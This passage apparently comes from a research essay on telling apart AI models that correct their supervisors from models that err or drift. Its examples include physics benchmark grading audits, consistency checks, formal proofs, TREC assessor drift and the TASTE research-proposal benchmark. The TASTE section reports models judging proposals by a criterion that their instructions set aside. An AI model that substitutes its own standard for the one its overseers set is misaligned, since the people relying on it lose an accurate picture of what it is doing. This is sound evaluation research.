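Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use. They changed the answer key to accept the choices they had seen the agents make. Each problem had more than one legitimate answer, so the agents hadn't corrected anyone.

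A larger audit had similar results. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review answers that six benchmarks had scored as wrong. They separated the model's errors from grading errors and from faulty questions or answer keys. On the three benchmarks based on public exercises, they blamed the model for only 4 of 152 cases. Some of the others were trivial. In one, the grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

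On these three benchmarks and one other, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They removed the faulty ones they found, but faulty questions on which Sol had received credit stayed in, so the corrected scores are somewhat too favorable to Sol. For another benchmark, CritPt, Ansari and colleagues did not have the official answers, so the physicists derived their own. Sol matched these on 83% of attempts at 56 problems, before anyone had repaired a question. Its published score on the full set of 70 was 32%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of problems, but the main cause appears to be how the answers were graded.

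### Logical consistency

Some mistakes show up even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for decisions that break a rule people can understand. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the person's criminal record.

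If a model contradicts itself on a share *k* of question pairs, where each pair is two versions of the same question, its error rate over both versions is at least *k*/2. The small models in the study by Yu and colleagues changed 24% to 45% of their preferences when two passages switched places, so at least 12% to 22% of their preferences were wrong, assuming that one passage in each pair really was better.

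Passing the consistency check proves much less than failing it, because a model can be consistently wrong. The check is particularly poor at detecting drift, since a student model that has adopted a different standard can apply it consistently.

The rule also has to be part of the standard. Even a rule that seems obvious, such as giving two copies of a passage the same grade, may not be. A searcher who has already read one copy may have no use for the other, so a model that grades the second copy lower might be following the request. Fluri and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by choosing rules that hardly anyone would dispute.

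### Outcomes that can be checked

For some tasks, real-world outcomes or a computer check can show who was right. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem among the open problems that AI agents have solved. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, along with a formal version, that solutions can blow up in finite time. Software can check a formal proof step by step, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether human experts would have labeled it correct.

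People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant, because a proof checker would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. Authority is divided as it is in search, with mathematicians deciding what they want proved and the checker establishing whether the proof does it.

Running a program on a set of tests provides a similar but weaker check. A program that passes may still fail on other inputs, or do something that its user never wanted and didn't think to test for.

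Relevance judgments can rarely be checked against a clear outcome. The closest check is whether the searcher could finish the task that prompted the search, but even then the searcher may not know what a better document would have added. Checkable tasks are also a biased sample because they tend to have well-defined standards, so a student model that corrects its supervisors on arithmetic could still drift when it judges essays.

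### The pattern of results

The next table lists the expected test results on disputed items in four situations, assuming the judge's errors are independent and the judge applies the supervisor's standard.

| What the student does | Independent judge | Supervisors' second look | Consistency checks | Checkable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the supervisor | Sides mostly with the student | Many labels change to the student's | Few failures | Usually favor the student |
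| Makes errors of its own | Sides mostly with the supervisor | Few labels change | Failures likely, unless the errors are systematic | Usually favor the supervisor |
| Applies a different standard | Sides mostly with the supervisor | Few labels change | Few failures | Depend on which standard the outcome measures |
| Imitates the supervisor | Almost no disputes to judge | Almost no disputes to review | Same failures as the supervisor | Equally good or bad for both |

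Systematic errors and a changed standard produce nearly the same results. To separate them, evaluators can write down the standard the student seems to follow and ask judges to apply it. If the student's departures from the labels on the dysarthria query make sense for a patient's sibling, it is probably judging relevance by that reader's needs. If no reasonable searcher would want what the student accepted, it is probably wrong.

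Imitation is easy to recognize by its high agreement with the supervisor, but it leaves little else to examine.

A real student will usually do several of these things at once. It may correct slips on long documents, misjudge technical ones and apply its own threshold to borderline ones. Averages over all disputed items would hide these differences, so evaluators should also break results down by item type.

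### When the human standard moves

All of these comparisons are harder to interpret if the supervisor's standard changes during the work. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), in *Relatively Relevant*, found evidence that this happens within a single TREC topic. TREC assessors judge documents in an arbitrary order, which the judgment files preserve, so the researchers could find pairs of nearly identical documents and count how far apart in that order the assessor had judged them.

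Pairs with conflicting judgments were farther apart in all three sets of documents, which shouldn't happen if the assessor made only random slips.

| Collection | Average distance, same judgment | Average distance, conflicting judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Government web pages | 165 | 248 |
| Older web collection | 207 | 455 |
| News articles | 63 | 89 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that assessors' idea of relevance shifts as they work. The shift mainly affected borderline cases. In the older web collection, pairs judged "not relevant" and "relevant" were 510 documents apart on average, but pairs judged "not relevant" and "highly relevant" were only 221 apart, hardly more than pairs judged consistently. This suggests that the most extreme contradictions were often slips, while the milder ones came from a shifting threshold.

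Assessors were also more consistent when they had seen similar documents in between, perhaps because these reminded them of their earlier decision. Sanderson and colleagues also suggest that an assessor who expects a certain number of relevant documents may become stricter after accepting many in a row, and more lenient after a long run of irrelevant ones.

The shift may also affect the ranking of systems. Sanderson and colleagues split each topic's relevant documents into those judged early and those judged late, and ranked 60 systems with each half. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.493, compared with an average of 0.752 for random halves. About 25% of system pairs changed order, compared with 12% for random halves. But most of the collection's PDF files were near the end, so the two halves also contained different kinds of documents. Some systems may have handled PDFs better,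 so the low tau probably overstates the effect of the shift.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a related problem, criteria drift, among people who grade language model outputs. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Some of the change in their criteria may therefore be an improvement, since they understand what they want better by the end.

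A model that hasn't changed can seem to have drifted when its assessor's standard changes. Suppose an assessor accepts 30% of the first 500 documents, becomes stricter, and accepts 20% of the next 500, although the mix of documents is the same. A model trained on the first batch still accepts 30% of the second, so it disagrees with the assessor on at least 10% of that batch. An evaluator who sees only those labels would blame the model.

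The evaluator could find the cause by putting some early documents back into later batches. If the assessor now rejects documents they accepted before, their standard has changed. The evaluator can then show them both verdicts and ask which they stand by. If they prefer the new one, the student needs new labels, but it made no mistake by the standard it was taught. If they prefer the old one, the later labels are wrong and the student's contrary judgments were right.

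### Judging research proposals

All of these difficulties arise when AI models judge research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research.

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each of which described a research problem.
2. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt.
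3. The four split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
4. The benchmark kept pairs of proposals on which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label.

This left 92 pairs. Researchers who had not taken part in the discussion agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model did so about 41% of the time.

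With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. A score would have to fall below about 40% to be clearly worse than chance, and no model scored that low.

Random errors in the labels can't explain the low scores. If two researchers are equally accurate and err independently, agreeing 77% of the time means each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87% on the benchmark, and a model that scores 60% would have a true accuracy of about 64%.

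The scores alone can't rule out errors that the researchers shared. If Fable 5 had been right on every pair, 40% of the labels would be wrong, and the other researchers would have had to share the error on at least 17% of pairs. This seems unlikely, but all ten researchers came from two organizations in the same field and could have common blind spots. They might also share a preference that is neither right nor wrong, such as one for certain research methods.

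The consistency check shows that the models made some errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to score lower.

There is also good evidence of drift on the benchmark's 18 pairs of proposals from the same prompt. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. Yet 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs relied mainly on the prompt, compared with 5% for pairs from different prompts. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy on the same-prompt pairs rose by 17 points.

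Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the other 74 pairs. If this figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched the labels on only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs. The models had judged proposals by whether they answered their prompts, a criterion that the instructions set aside. This is drift even if proposals that answer their prompts are better in some other sense, and we can identify it without knowing which proposals were good.

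The remaining disagreements are harder to classify, but the researchers' discussions give some idea of what they might involve. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the researchers' reasons for disagreeing with each other. The last column adds the kind of evidence that could settle each type of dispute.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
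| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Reading that work |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize | 23% | Running the experiment |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision by whoever sets the standard |
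| Other reasons | 19% | Varies |

A model could correct a researcher who misread a proposal or didn't know the earlier work. It could also make better predictions about a technique. But if it gives novelty more weight than the researchers do, it is applying its own standard. The benchmark uses one overall preference, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

Discussion did not remove the disagreements. Agreement between the two pairs of researchers was 53% before discussion and 49% afterward. It reached 68% only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Talking may have cleared up misreadings, but it may also have moved two colleagues toward a view that the other pair didn't share. Discussion therefore does not replace a blind second look.

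It would help if researchers and models predicted specific results, such as whether a technique will still work on a different model, and scored importance and novelty on separate scales. When they disagree about a prediction, the model could be correcting the researchers, but how much weight to give importance and novelty is for the researchers or their funders to decide. Researchers from other organizations could then judge the disputed pairs blind, and the original researchers could rejudge some of their own pairs months later.

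Carrying out the proposals would give the best evidence, but it would be expensive. They were modeled on human-written proposals that assume four months of work by one or two people, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, computing for all 50 could cost $3 million. Carrying out both proposals in 20 of the disputed pairs would cost less, but one side would need to be right in at least 15 of them for the result to be clearly better than chance.

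Outcomes that are easier to obtain tend to measure something other than judgment. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly a paper would gather citations, and found that they were quite bad at it. The paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of research taste. A model that predicted citations better than experts do might have better judgment, or it might only be better at predicting what is fashionable. Specific predictions about experiments avoid this problem, because researchers can write down in advance what result would prove each prediction wrong.
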